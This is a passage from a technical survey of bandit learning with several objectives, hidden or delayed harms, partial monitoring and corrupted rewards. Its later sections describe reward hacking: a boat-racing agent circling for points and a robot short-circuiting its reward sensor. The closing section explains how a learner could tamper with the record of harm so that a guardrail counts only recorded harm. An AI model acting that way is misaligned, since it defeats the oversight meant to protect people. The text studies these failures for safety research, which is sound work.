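Anyone who wants more cures and fewer injuries will prefer drug B to drug C. The other rankings, and the regret from giving a patient drug A, depend on how cures are compared with injuries.

| Method of comparison | Best drug | Regret from one pull of A |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto comparison | A, B and D | 0 |
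| Weighted sum, an injury cancels one cure | A | 0 |
| Weighted sum, an injury cancels five cures | B | 0.2 |
| Strict priority, fewest injuries first | D | 0.09, counted in injuries |
| Limit of 5% on injuries | B | 0.05 |

### Pareto comparison

One arm dominates another if it is at least as good on every item in the list and better on at least one. The arms that no other arm dominates form the Pareto front, which here consists of A, B and D.

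In 2013, Drugan and Nowe proposed Pareto UCB1, a bandit algorithm for finding these arms, in *Designing multi-objective multi-armed bandits algorithms*. The learner first pulls every arm once. From then on, it adds a margin for uncertainty to each average in an arm's list, discards every arm that another arm dominates on these adjusted averages, and picks at random from the rest.

The Pareto regret of an arm is the smallest amount that, added to every item in its list, would stop other arms from dominating it. For drug C this is 0.01, because C would then match B's share of uninjured patients. With $m$ items in each list and $|A^*|$ arms on the front, Drugan and Nowe prove that the expected regret after $n$ rounds is at most

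$$\sum_{i \notin A^*} \frac{8\log\left(n\sqrt[4]{m|A^*|}\right)}{\Delta_i} + \left(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\right)\sum_{i\notin A^*}\Delta_i,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the Pareto regret of arm $i$. With the four drugs, this improves on always giving the worst drug only after about 1.15 million rounds.

The guarantee gives little protection from harm. Drugan and Nowe want the learner to pull all the arms on the front equally often, so in the long run a third of patients would get drug A, and the learner would incur no regret. A drug that cured 71 percent of patients and injured every one of them would also be on the front, because no other drug cures as many. Longer lists make this worse, because one arm is less likely to dominate another. If ten items vary independently and at random, the chance that one given arm dominates another is only 1 in 1,024, so nearly every arm may end up on the front.

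### Weighted sums

A weighted sum multiplies each item by a weight and adds the results. Regret is then the difference between the best arm's total and the chosen arm's total. This is the negative reward from the start of the report, and all the results about penalties in the expected payoff apply to it.

Some arms on the Pareto front never have the highest weighted total, whichever weights are used. In Drugan and Nowe's example, four arms on the front have average rewards of (0.55, 0.50), (0.53, 0.51), (0.52, 0.54) and (0.50, 0.57). If the first objective has a weight of 7/12, the first and last arms tie at about 0.5292, and the third arm falls just short at 0.5283. At any other weight, the third arm trails one of those two by more. A designer who wanted the third arm's compromise could not get it by adjusting the weights.

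The Chebyshev function can select the arm with (0.52, 0.54). For each arm, it measures how far each item is above a reference point, multiplies that distance by the item's weight, and uses the smallest result as the arm's score. With equal weights and a reference point of 0.495 for both items, the arm with (0.52, 0.54) scores highest. The designer has to choose the reference point as well as the weights.

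The result also depends on whether the learner applies such a function to averages or to individual patients. Suppose half of all patients are both cured and injured, and the other half are neither. The cure rate and the share of uninjured patients are both 0.5, so the smaller of the two is 0.5. But each patient scores 0 on either being cured or being uninjured, so the smaller score is 0 for every patient. Drugan and Nowe's regret uses the averages.

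In each round, their scalarized algorithm picks a weighting at random from a fixed set and runs a standard optimistic algorithm for it. They measure regret separately for each weighting, and note that these regrets don't show whether the learner has found all the arms on the Pareto front. In their simulations with yes-or-no rewards, Pareto UCB1 did best.

### Strict priorities

Under a strict priority (lexicographic) ordering, the learner compares arms on the most important item first and considers the next item only if there is a tie. An arm with expected rewards of (5, 5, 2) therefore beats one with (5, 4, 8).

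A learner can never prove that two arms are exactly tied, however many times it pulls them. Hüyük and Tekin (2019), in *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit*, call this the identifiability problem. If two drugs appear to injure equally many patients, their true rates may still differ by a tiny amount, and that difference would decide which drug is preferred. With noise of standard deviation 1, detecting a difference of 0.001 takes on the order of a million pulls of each arm.

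Priority-based regret counts an arm's loss only on the first item where it falls short of the best arm, while priority-free regret keeps a total for every item and counts gains as negative regret. Drug A has 9 percentage points more injuries than drug D and 50 points more cures. Its priority-based regret is 0.09 for injuries and 0 for cures, and its priority-free regret is 0.09 for injuries and −0.5 for cures.

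One of their algorithms avoids the problem by assuming that the learner knows the best arm's average on every item, though not which arm it is. The learner keeps the arms whose observed averages are all close to these values and picks among them at random. If no arm qualifies, it tries each arm once more. Total expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. An arm that differs clearly from the best arm on any item is easy to rule out. If an arm falls short by 0.1 on the more important of two items and matches the best arm on the other, the bound on its contribution to regret is about 1,850. If it also differs by 0.5 on the other item, the bound drops to about 255.

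Without such knowledge, Hüyük and Tekin's learner settles for arms that are close to the best, so it may accept slightly more injuries than a strict ordering would allow. The bound on priority-free regret then grows as $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors.

Xue, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Lower Bound*, propose two algorithms that improve on this rate with different kinds of prior knowledge. LexElim-Out eliminates arms one item at a time and needs to know how many arms tie at each stage. LexElim-In uses all the items in every round but needs a number $\lambda$ such that, for every arm $a$ and every item $i$ after the first,

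$$\mu^i(a)-\mu^i(a_*) \le \lambda\,\max_{j<i}\big\{\mu^j(a_*)-\mu^j(a)\big\},$$

where $a_*$ is the best arm and $\mu^i(a)$ is the average of item $i$. In words, $\lambda$ limits how much an arm can gain on a minor item for each unit that it loses on a more important one.

This can greatly reduce the number of pulls needed to reject an arm. If an arm is worse than the best by 0.01 on safety and by 0.5 on cures, then with $\lambda = 1$ the main factor in that number falls from 10,000 to 16. In simulations with ten arms, three items and 10,000 rounds, a standard algorithm that used only the first item had linear regret on the other two, while both new algorithms had sublinear regret on all three.

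But if $\lambda$ is too low, LexElim-In can discard the safest arm. Suppose one drug injures one percentage point more patients than the safest drug but cures 50 points more. The correct $\lambda$ is then at least 50. If the designer sets it to 1, the algorithm can eliminate the safest drug for its poor cure rate after about 10,000 pulls of each. It would need about 3.7 million pulls of each to detect the difference in injuries at 99 percent confidence. The designer can't discover the mistake from the data in time, so they have to know beforehand how large a harmful arm's advantage in cures can be relative to its added harm. Xue and colleagues list removing the need for $\lambda$ as future work.

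Strict priority may not be what anyone wants. If avoiding injury always comes first and treating no one causes no injury, then treating no one is the best arm.

### A separate limit for each harm

The designer can instead set a limit $\rho_j$ for each harm $j$ and let the learner look for the highest reward among arms that respect all of them. The regret that Chen and colleagues use for one limit extends to

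$$\max\big(\mu^*-\mu_a,\ \nu_{a,1}-\rho_1,\ \dots,\ \nu_{a,m}-\rho_m\big),$$

where $\nu_{a,j}$ is arm $a$'s risk of harm $j$. Because this takes the maximum, an arm that is 0.05 over one limit has the same regret as an arm that is 0.05 over all of them. The constrained Thompson sampling of Gangrade and Saligrama can enforce several limits at once, starting from a known safe action.

With a separate limit on each harm, the designer does not have to decide how many headaches equal a stroke. But if an arm has five possible harms and each has a probability under 1 percent, the limits guarantee only that the probability of at least one harm is under 5 percent. If each probability is just under 1 percent, the total is close to 5 percent when no patient has more than one harm, about 4.9 percent when the harms are independent, and about 1 percent when they always occur together. To keep the total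 under 1 percent in every case, the designer would have to keep the probability of each harm under 0.2 percent.

The limits can also favour the more dangerous arm. An arm with five independent risks of 0.99 percent each passes, although it harms almost 5 percent of patients, while an arm with a single risk of 1.5 percent fails.

### One event that covers several harms

Another option is to define a single yes-or-no event, $H = 1$, that occurs if any of the five harms does. The guardrail bounds of Bengio and colleagues then apply unchanged, because the proofs require only that each hypothesis assign a probability to $H$.

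This can be less strict than adding up the separate limits. Suppose there are five plausible hypotheses, and under each one the arm causes a different one of the five harms in 1 percent of patients and none of the others. The worst case for each harm is 1 percent, so the worst cases add up to 5 percent. But the probability of at least one harm is only 1 percent under every hypothesis, so the worst case for $H$ is 1 percent.

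The confidence level also stays the same however many harms the learner bounds, because all the bounds hold whenever the true hypothesis stays in the plausible set. If the learner instead computed five separate bounds that each held with 99 percent confidence, all five would be guaranteed to hold together with only 95 percent confidence.

However, the guarantee covers only the harms included in the definition of $H$. If the definition lists death, stroke and liver damage, a drug that causes addiction can pass with an estimated risk near zero, even if the hypotheses predict the addiction. A definition as broad as "any unwanted effect" would exclude almost every drug. A single threshold also ignores severity. With $C$ at 1 percent, the guardrail permits a drug that kills 0.9 percent of patients and rejects one that gives 2 percent a headache. A designer can define separate events for death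 and minor effects, but must then again set a limit for each one.

### When the learner is unsure how bad an injury is

A Bayesian might prefer to put the weights into the prior too. Suppose an arm gains 10 and causes one injury. The learner is 90 percent sure that an injury weighs 1 and 10 percent sure that it weighs 100. The arm's expected value is

$$0.9\,(10-1)+0.1\,(10-100) = -0.9,$$

so the learner prefers a safe arm worth 0.

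This calculation assumes that the gain of 10 means the same thing under both views. If they are views about what is valuable, nothing may settle that. Halving every number in the second view changes none of the choices it recommends, since it still counts an injury as ten times as important as the gain. But the gain is now 5 and the injury 50, and the average becomes $8.1-4.5$, or +3.6. (Changing only the injury to 50 and leaving the gain at 10 would give +4.1, but that would be a milder view of injuries as well as a different unit.)

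We could equally well use an injury as the unit of value under each view. The arm is still worth 9 under the first view. Under the second, the gain is worth a tenth of an injury, so the arm is worth −0.9. The weighted average is then +8.01. The decision therefore depends on whether the two views share a unit of gain or a unit of injury, even though the learner's opinions are the same in both cases.

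A natural remedy is to rescale each view so that its worst available arm scores 0 and its best scores 1, but the choice between two arms can then depend on a third that neither view would choose. With only the risky arm and the safe one available, the risky arm averages 0.9 and the safe arm 0.1. Adding a third arm that loses 1,000 and injures nobody widens the first view's original range of scores far more than the second's, which puts the safe arm slightly ahead.

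If we choose the arm with the best worst case over the views, the choice still depends on how each view is scaled. Suppose one arm is worth 2 under the first view and 5 under the second, and another is worth 3 and 1. The worst cases are 2 and 1, so we choose the first arm. If we multiply the second view's numbers by ten, the worst cases become 2 and 3, and we choose the second arm.

A rule that depends only on whether a plausible view ranks the arm below the safe one needs no common unit, because rescaling never changes that ranking. Harm probabilities don't need one either. If the injury counts as harm on one view but not the other, the average probability of harm is 0.10 whatever units the views use for value. The drawback is that the learner ignores the size of the gain or the injury.

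### Whether one number is enough

The larger dispute is whether a single number can represent everything a learner should care about. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes that maximizing reward is sufficient to produce the abilities people associate with intelligence. It treats reward as a scalar (a single number) and argues that a scalar can represent a wide range of goals, including weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk.

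Vamplew and co-authors (2022) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a single reward number can't account for some aspects of natural and artificial intelligence. They argue that even if it could produce intelligent behaviour, it would carry an unacceptable risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour. They recommend keeping the objectives separate.

One argument for measuring harm with a single number is that the learner has to choose one arm, and any consistent ranking of a finite list of arms can be written as scores. Strict priorities are harder to represent this way when outcomes are uncertain, because with any finite penalty for a death, the learner will still accept a small enough risk of death to cure a headache. But most people would also accept some risks like this, since they will drive to a pharmacy to buy a headache pill.

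A combined score is enough to make a choice once someone has settled the weights, but the case for separate records is stronger when the weights may change. Suppose a learner has stored only the combined scores of drugs A and B, which are 0.2 and 0.4 when each injury cancels five cures. If a doctor later decides that an injury cancels only one cure, the learner can't work out the new scores from these numbers. A learner that has kept the cure and injury rates can recalculate the scores and finds that A is now better.

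### Arms with several possible distributions

An outcome can also be hard to summarize because nobody knows its probabilities. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studies arms whose outcomes can be lists of symptoms or traffic counts. Each arm has an unknown set of possible probability distributions, called a credal set. Each time the learner pulls the arm, the outcome is drawn from a distribution in that set, and this distribution can change arbitrarily from round to round.

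The motivation comes partly from the Ellsberg paradox. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a bet that pays $100 if a red ball is drawn more when the draw is from the first urn, and the same goes for black. A single prior for each urn can't explain this, because the values of the red and black bets on each urn would have to add up to $100. If the share of red balls in the second urn can be anything from 40 to 60 percent, and people value each bet by its worst case, then both bets on that urn are worth $40 and both bets on the first are worth $50.

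The learner aims for the arm with the best worst case. If $H(x)$ is the credal set of arm $x$ and $r$ is the reward, regret over $N$ rounds is

$$N\max_x\min_{\zeta\in H(x)}\mathbb{E}_{\zeta}[r] \;-\; \min_{\nu}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n=1}^{N} r_n\right],$$

where $\nu$ ranges over all the ways in which outcomes can vary within the credal sets.

For example, let a cure score 1 and a serious reaction −2. One drug cures 70 percent of patients and causes reactions in 0 to 30 percent, so its worst-case average score is 0.1. A second drug cures 50 percent and causes reactions in 5 percent, for an average of 0.4. A learner that always gives the second drug has no regret, even if the first drug causes reactions in only 5 percent of patients throughout and would have averaged 0.6.

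In one of Kosoy's examples, a doctor sets the doses of several medicines each month for a patient with three symptoms. The doctor can predict the first symptom from studies, apart from one unknown number for each patient. The second is unpredictable, and the third depends on the other two in a partly known way. Standard bandit models fit this case badly because they assume either that a treatment's outcomes follow fixed probabilities or that rewards vary with the dose in a regular way. Kosoy instead assumes that the credal sets depend on the dose in a regular, roughly linear way, and proves a regret bound that grows as $\sqrt N$, up to logarithmic factors, even with infinitely many possible doses.

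The learner needs to observe the symptoms as well as the reward, because the reward alone may not be enough to determine which distributions are possible. But the theory still scores each outcome with a single reward function, which requires weighting the symptoms against each other and against the cost of the medicines. Credal sets therefore handle unpredictable harms but don't determine how to compare them.

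### Learning ten kinds of human judgement

If designers can't write down the weights, a learner might learn values from people's reactions. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested this in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, using a bandit with 50 arms. Each arm was a short description of an action, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay a taxi driver after the ride. For each of ten values (morality, compassion, fairness, honesty, integrity, loyalty, enjoyability, difficulty, and the action's effects on social status and popularity), 20 people rated every action from 0 to 100.

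The agent learned on 25 of the actions. In each of 1,000 rounds, it used a form of Thompson sampling to choose from ten actions and received the chosen action's average rating plus some noise. A second phase of 1,000 rounds tested it on the other 25 actions, without further learning. Wynn and colleagues counted any action with a rating below 50 as bad.

The agent also had a table of how similar each pair of actions was. If it got a low reward for stealing, it could lower its estimates for similar actions without trying them. Some tables came from human judgements and others from 20 language models. For comparison, one table rated actions as similar if their descriptions were similar in length. The numbers below are average counts of bad actions per 1,000 rounds.

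| Value | Learning, human similarity | Learning, text length | New actions, human similarity | New actions, text length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 38 | 594 | 18 | 438 |
| Fairness | 15 | 530 | 3 | 430 |
| Honesty | 35 | 633 | 75 | 547 |
| Social status | 69 | 654 | 268 | 572 |
| Compassion | 57 | 650 | 410 | 562 |

The agent did much better with human similarity judgements than with text length, though text length is a very weak baseline. Even with the human judgements, it chose a bad action in 41 percent of rounds when it had to apply what it had learned about compassion to new actions.

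The language models' tables agreed with the human one only moderately, with correlations between 0.06 and 0.40. Agents with more human-like tables generally earned higher ratings. For new actions, the correlation between agreement and average rating was 0.63 for morality but −0.24 for difficulty. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because people differ in what they find difficult.

For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, agents with more human-like tables took more bad actions while learning, even though their average ratings were higher. Wynn and colleagues found that these agents chose more actions rated just below 50 but far fewer rated near 0. A yes-or-no count of harm therefore made them look less safe, because it treated mildly bad actions the same as the worst ones.

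The agents learned each value in a separate experiment, from a single score averaged across raters. No agent had to choose between an honest action and a compassionate one.

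## Harm that the learner does not observe

A drug can damage a patient's kidneys for years before any symptom appears. If a trial records only blood pressure and headaches, a learner can give the drug to thousands of patients without learning whether it damages their kidneys.

Suppose hypothesis A is that the drug is harmless, and hypothesis B is that it damages the kidneys of everyone who takes it. Both make the same predictions about blood pressure and headaches. A has a prior probability of 0.95 and B has 0.05. After any reading $z$, Bayes' rule gives

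$$\frac{P(A\mid z)}{P(B\mid z)} = \frac{P(z\mid A)}{P(z\mid B)}\cdot\frac{0.95}{0.05} = 1\cdot 19 .$$

The odds are still 19 to 1 after a million patients. The learner can stay just as wrong even if it pulls the arm in every round, unlike in incomplete learning, where it stays wrong because it stops pulling an arm. Watching a mentor give the drug doesn't help unless the mentor knows about the drug's effect on the kidneys and the learner can draw conclusions from the mentor's choice.

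Because the learner does not observe the harm, the prior and the thresholds determine whether a guardrail permits the drug. A guardrail that averages over the hypotheses computes a 0.05 probability of harm in every round. It permits the drug forever if its threshold $C$ is 0.1 and forbids it forever if $C$ is 0.01. The guardrail based on the plausible set also forbids the drug forever if $\alpha$ is at most 0.05, because the set then contains B. If the prior probability of B were 0.15, the averaging guardrail would forbid the drug even with $C$ at 0.1.

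Hidden harm also changes what a Bayes-optimal learner accepts. Suppose the drug is worth 1 per patient under A and $-L$ under B, a safe drug is worth 0, and the discount factor is 0.99. If one pull revealed the truth, the learner would try the drug for any $L$ below 1,900, because it could stop after one bad result. When no pull reveals anything, it never gets a reason to stop, so the drug is worth

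$$100\,(0.95 - 0.05\,L),$$

which is positive only for $L$ below 19. The learner is therefore a hundred times less tolerant of the loss. But with $L$ at 10 it still gives every patient the drug, and if B is true, it loses 10 on each of them.

Even a slight difference in the readings would let the learner make progress. Suppose 50 percent of patients get headaches under A and 51 percent under B. If B is true, each patient shifts the log odds towards B by an average of 0.0002, so about 14,700 patients would have damaged kidneys by the time the odds on A fell from 19 to 1 to even.

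### Partial monitoring

Partial monitoring is the general theory of learners that never see their losses. *Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) describes such a problem with two tables, which the learner knows in advance. One gives the loss for each combination of action and outcome, and the other gives the signal. In each round, the learner picks an action and the environment picks an outcome. The learner suffers the loss but sees only the signal.

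A learner can sometimes compare two actions without seeing either loss. In one example, a seller names a price and each buyer has a secret maximum. The seller loses a fixed amount if the price is too high, and loses the difference if the buyer would have paid more. The seller sees only whether the buyer buys, so a sale at \$2 doesn't reveal whether that buyer would have paid \$3. But if 70 percent of buyers accept \$2 and 40 percent accept \$3, then 30 percent have a maximum of exactly \$2 (assuming whole-dollar maximums), and the seller can work out which price loses less on average.

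The general condition is that signal frequencies determine the difference in average loss. Let $\ell_i$ be the list of action $i$'s losses, one for each outcome, and let $S_k$ be a table of 0s and 1s that shows which outcomes produce each of action $k$'s signals. A game is globally observable if, for every pair of actions $i$ and $j$, there are lists of weights $v_k$ such that

$$\ell_i - \ell_j = \sum_k S_k^{\top} v_k .$$

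The learner can then estimate the difference between any two average losses by summing the signal frequencies with these weights. A game is locally observable if the learner can compare any two close rivals by playing only those two and any others that are equally good whenever the two are tied. The pricing game fails this stricter condition because comparing \$1 with \$3 also requires trying \$2.

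Bartók and colleagues prove that every finite game with random outcomes belongs to one of four classes, according to the smallest worst-case regret any algorithm can guarantee.

| Class | Condition | Growth of regret | After a million rounds, without constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is best whatever happens | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | Locally observable | $\sqrt{T}$ | 1,000 |
| Hard | Only globally observable | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
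| Hopeless | Not globally observable | $T$ | 1,000,000 |

The growth rate given for easy games omits logarithmic factors. Ordinary bandits with more than one arm worth considering are easy games. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) explains the difference between the two middle classes by how much the learner must give up to get information, which is less in an easy game than in a hard one. When an adversary chooses the outcomes, Bartók and colleagues' classification omits some special cases. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2019) adds them and corrects earlier proofs.

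One example of a hopeless game has two actions and six outcomes. The first action loses 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, depending on the outcome, and the second loses 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 or 1. The learner can tell the first four outcomes apart, but the fifth and sixth produce the same signal. Suppose the first outcome happens 45 percent of the time and the shared signal appears in all other rounds. If that signal always comes from the fifth outcome, the first action is better by an average of 0.6 per round. If it always comes from the sixth, the second action is better by 0.5. The learner sees the same signals in both cases, so any algorithm has an average regret of at least 0.27 per round in one of them.

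The kidney drug example is a hopeless game for the same reason, even though the learner knows exactly how bad kidney damage is. A better algorithm can't move a game out of this class, so the designer has to change the signals, for instance by adding a kidney test.

### Paying to observe

If the test exists but costs money, the problem is the bandit of Krueger and colleagues, in which the learner sees a reward only if it pays a fee. They place it in the hard class because the fee is the same no matter how similar two arms are.

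The learner needs on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ observations to notice a difference of $\Delta$ between two arms. In an ordinary bandit, it loses only $\Delta$ each time it pulls the worse arm, so it loses about $1/\Delta$ over the whole search. With a fee of 1 per observation, it loses about $1/\Delta^2$. A learner that never notices the difference can lose $\Delta T$ over $T$ rounds. When $T$ is one million, these last two losses are equal at $\Delta = 0.01$, where each is about 10,000, or $T^{2/3}$.

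The learner also has to decide when to stop gathering observations, and it stops too early if it looks only one observation ahead. Suppose one arm is known to give an average reward of 0.6 and the other has a Beta(3,3) posterior, with a mean of 0.5. A single success would raise that mean only to 0.57, which wouldn't change the learner's choice, so one observation appears worthless. Two successes, which have probability 2/7, would raise it to 0.625, or 0.025 more per round than the known arm. With 10,000 rounds left, the pair of observations is therefore worth about 71 units of reward.

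Krueger and colleagues therefore estimate how many observations in a row, $\hat m$, would bring the second-best arm's mean up to the best arm's. The learner pays the fee $c$ as long as

$$c\,\hat m < \alpha\,\widehat{\text{Regret}},$$

where the right-hand side is the regret it expects if it commits to the best-looking arm now, multiplied by an adjustable factor (unrelated to the cut-off for the plausible set). In simulations of 10,000 rounds with fees of 2 and 50, this rule never quite beat the best competing method, but its performance depended less on the fee. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, treat paid observation as a planning problem that includes the learner's own changing beliefs.

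Krueger and colleagues note that a learner should pull an arm it believes to be worse only if it will give up some reward to see the result. If it pulls a possibly harmful arm without seeing the result, it takes the risk and learns nothing. Their rule for when to stop observing assumes that the arms never change. If a manufacturer alters the drug after the learner has stopped requesting tests, the learner won't notice.

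### Rewards that stay hidden

In other problems the learner can't get an observation on request. A supervisor may go home, or a sensor may cover only part of a building. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) studies learners whose rewards pass through a monitor, which either shows the true reward or hides it. The learner can influence the monitor, for example by pressing a button or moving to an area with sensors, but some rewards may never become visible.

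A learner that can never observe a particular reward can't distinguish the true environment from others that differ only in that reward. Kazemipour and colleagues aim for the policy that is best in the worst of these environments. In their example, going right leads to a snake and going up leads to gold. Going left leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the learner never sees which. After enough attempts, it acts as if left leads to a snake and takes the gold, even if the treasure is there.

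Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm has to avoid two errors. Standard exploration gives rarely observed rewards a bonus that shrinks with each observation. If a reward is never visible, the bonus never shrinks and the learner keeps trying to see it. If the learner instead assumes the worst about everything unseen, it may avoid a reward that it could have observed with some persistence. The algorithm therefore assumes the worst about unseen rewards when it plans for reward, and alternates this with a separate exploration procedure that looks for observable rewards. The researchers prove the first bound on how much experience such a learner needs. In more than 48 benchmarks, their algorithm learned faster than an earlier one.

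This method forbids the kidney drug however small the prior probability of B, as long as a safe alternative has a visible reward above the minimum. But the learner has to try the drug repeatedly before it concludes that kidney damage will never show up. If the monitor reveals the damage in 1 percent of pulls, the learner needs 299 pulls to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. The algorithm suits harms that can be tolerated a few hundred times. It also can't choose between two drugs if the rewards of both are hidden, because it gives both the same worst case.

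### False readings

Kazemipour and colleagues assume that any reward the monitor shows is the true one. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, drop this assumption. In their model, a state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$, but the learner sees

$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big),$$

where $C_s$ can change the reward in any way. One of their examples is a boat-racing program that earned a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. Another is a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. This is different from random noise, which the learner could average out, since the shower gives the same false reading every time.

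If reward readings can be corrupted in every possible way, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image that produces the same readings. Suppose drug 1 has a reading of 0.9 and drug 2 a reading of 0.2. The readings may be correct, or the true rewards may be 0.1 and 0.8, with a sensor that turns each reward $r$ into $1-r$. A learner that gives drug 1 to a share $s$ of patients has a regret of $0.7(1-s)$ per patient in the first world and $0.7s$ in its mirror image. At least one of these is 0.35 or more, and further readings can't help because they are the same in both worlds.

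A Bayesian learner can do badly even when few readings are false. Everitt and colleagues consider a learner that maximizes expected true reward and uses the readings only as evidence. It can move freely between states, there are no traps, and at most two readings are false. Its worst-case regret per round can still approach $1 - 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of states that might have false readings.

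For example, suppose ten drugs have readings of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. After trying them all, the learner settles on the drug with the reading of 1.0. In one possible world, that drug's true reward is 0.1 and the drug with the reading of 0.1 has a true reward of 1. Only two readings are false, but the learner loses 0.9 per round forever. If it distrusts perfect scores and picks the drug with a reading of 0.9 instead, that choice is just as bad in another possible world. This is a worst-case result, so a learner whose prior correctly assigns low probability to such worlds can still do well on average.

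The learner can escape this problem if it gets information about a state from somewhere else. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the only evidence about the shower's reward is the sensor reading the robot gets while standing in the shower. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which the learner can also observe a state's reward from other states. If at most $q$ states give false readings, the learner can find the true reward of every state as long as it can observe each one either from a state known to be reliable or from more than $2q$ different states. More than $2q$ states are enough because most of their readings must then be true. A Bayesian learner that maximizes expected true reward then has sublinear regret.

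Suppose two clinics each report on both of two drugs, and at most one clinic is unreliable. If both report a score of 0 for drug 1 and 1 for drug 2, the scores must be correct, because otherwise both clinics would be wrong. If each clinic reports only on its own drug, the same scores may be right, but both drugs may instead be bad, or both may be good. When two clinics disagree about a drug, the learner needs a third clinic's report to decide which is right.

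This helps especially with dangerous arms, because a learner with one reliable source can find out about an arm before pulling it. However, the limit $q$ has to allow for faults that several sources share. If three clinics use the same defective kidney test, a majority vote among them confirms the error. Everitt and colleagues think the assumption is natural for faulty sensors but less natural for human misjudgement, because people may make the same mistake wherever the learner asks.

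Without a second source, the learner can still avoid concentrating on a false reading by choosing at random among many states with good scores. If two out of a hundred good scores are false, it picks a false one 2 percent of the time. Everitt and colleagues show that this approach, called quantilization, can be more robust when truly good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. Even a 2 percent rate would be too high, though, if one of the two falsely scored states were lethal.

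### Preferences that the learner has to ask about

A learner may see exactly what an arm does without knowing whether people consider it harmful. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, study a bandit of this kind. Arm $a$ produces outcome 1 with unknown probability $\phi_a$ and outcome 0 otherwise, and a person has an unknown preference $\theta_a$ between 0 and 1 for outcome 1. The arm's average reward is

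$$\phi_a\theta_a + (1-\phi_a)(1-\theta_a),$$

which the learner never sees. It can spend a round asking the person about an arm, which costs 1 and gives a yes-or-no answer with probability $\theta_a$ of yes.

If an arm produces outcome 1 in 90 percent of pulls, its average reward is 0.74 when the person's preference is 0.8 and 0.26 when it is 0.2. Before the learner has asked the person anything, the expected preference is 0.5, so every arm has an expected reward of 0.5, whatever its outcomes. Until it asks, the learner can find out how often each arm produces each outcome by pulling the arms, but this doesn't help it decide which arm to choose.

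Thompson sampling never asks, for the same reason that it never gives up reward for an observation, so it averages 0.5 per round forever. With sixteen arms, the best one is worth about 0.80 on average, so the regret is about 0.30 per round. Asking at a fixed rate also leads to linear regret, because the learner keeps giving up reward for questions it no longer needs. A learner that explores for a fixed period and then stops always has some chance of settling permanently on the wrong arm.

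Jeon and Van Roy use information-directed sampling, an algorithm that Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2014. In each round it picks a policy, possibly a random mix of two actions, that minimizes

$$\frac{(\text{expected regret this round})^2}{\text{expected information gained}} .$$

At the start, a pull and a question provide the same amount of information, but with sixteen arms the expected regret is about 0.30 for a pull and 1.80 for a question, so the learner begins by pulling arms. Pulls become less informative as the learner becomes familiar with the arms' outcomes. Once a pull provides less than about a tenth as much information as a question, the learner starts mixing in questions.

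Regret provably grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$, up to a logarithmic factor. The constants are so large that, with sixteen arms, the bound doesn't fall below Thompson sampling's regret until about four trillion rounds. In experiments on ten random problems with sixteen arms, regret grew roughly as $\sqrt T$. Learners that first explored for 3,200 or 16,000 rounds (100 or 500 tries of each action) still failed to find the best arm in a significant number of cases.

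Jeon and Van Roy suspect that $\sqrt T$ is the true rate. This is compatible with the $T^{2/3}$ rate for problems in which each observation adds to the learner's loss. *Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring* (2020) gives the same $T^{2/3}$ rate for hard games, up to logarithmic factors. That rate is for the worst case, in which two arms are as hard to tell apart as possible, while Jeon and Van Roy average over problems drawn from the prior, where such near-ties are rare. After $m$ questions, the learner can still confuse arms that differ by about $1/\sqrt m$. The chance that the best two are that close is also about $1/\sqrt m$, so the average loss from confusing them is about $T/m$. This equals the loss from asking the questions when $m$ is about $\sqrt T$.

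The result depends on honest answers from a person who understands the outcome. Someone who doesn't know that a drug damages kidneys can't tell the learner to avoid it.

### Harm that shows only later

Krueger and colleagues assume that the learner sees a reward as soon as it pays the cost of observing it, and leave delays to later work. Suppose a drug harms half of all patients, but the harm takes 200 rounds to appear. A learner that would have stopped after five patients if the harm had appeared immediately will instead treat about 205, and the drug will harm about 100 of them.

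The learner also has to wait until a patient's 200 rounds have passed before counting that patient as unharmed. If it counts the first 200 patients as unharmed immediately, a Beta(1,1) prior becomes Beta(1,201) and the estimated harm rate falls to 0.5 percent, just before the first injuries appear. If it waits, the estimate stays at 50 percent until the first results arrive. A designer can also limit how many patients receive the drug before then. If the delay is longer than the trial, no result arrives in time, and the problem is as hopeless as in the kidney drug example.

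### Tampering with the record of harm

A learner that learns about harm from a record can prevent a bad entry by avoiding harm or by interfering with the record. Bengio and colleagues consider two hypotheses about the yes-or-no variable $H$: that $H = 1$ when harm has occurred, and that $H = 1$ when harm has been recorded. While the record works, the two hypotheses make the same predictions, so their odds stay at the prior odds, as with A and B, however carefully the record is kept.

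If the record fails, the data favour the wrong hypothesis. Suppose the two hypotheses start with equal weight, and a patient suffers a harm but the entry is blank. The "occurred" hypothesis assumes a working record, which would show the harm with probability 0.99, so under it a blank entry has probability 0.01. The "recorded" hypothesis describes the actual record, including its faults, and suppose that under it the blank entry has probability 1. The weight of "occurred" then falls from 0.5 to about 0.01, and to about 0.0001 after a second such blank entry. With $\alpha$ at 0.001, "occurred" is then outside the plausible set, and the guardrail considers only recorded harm.

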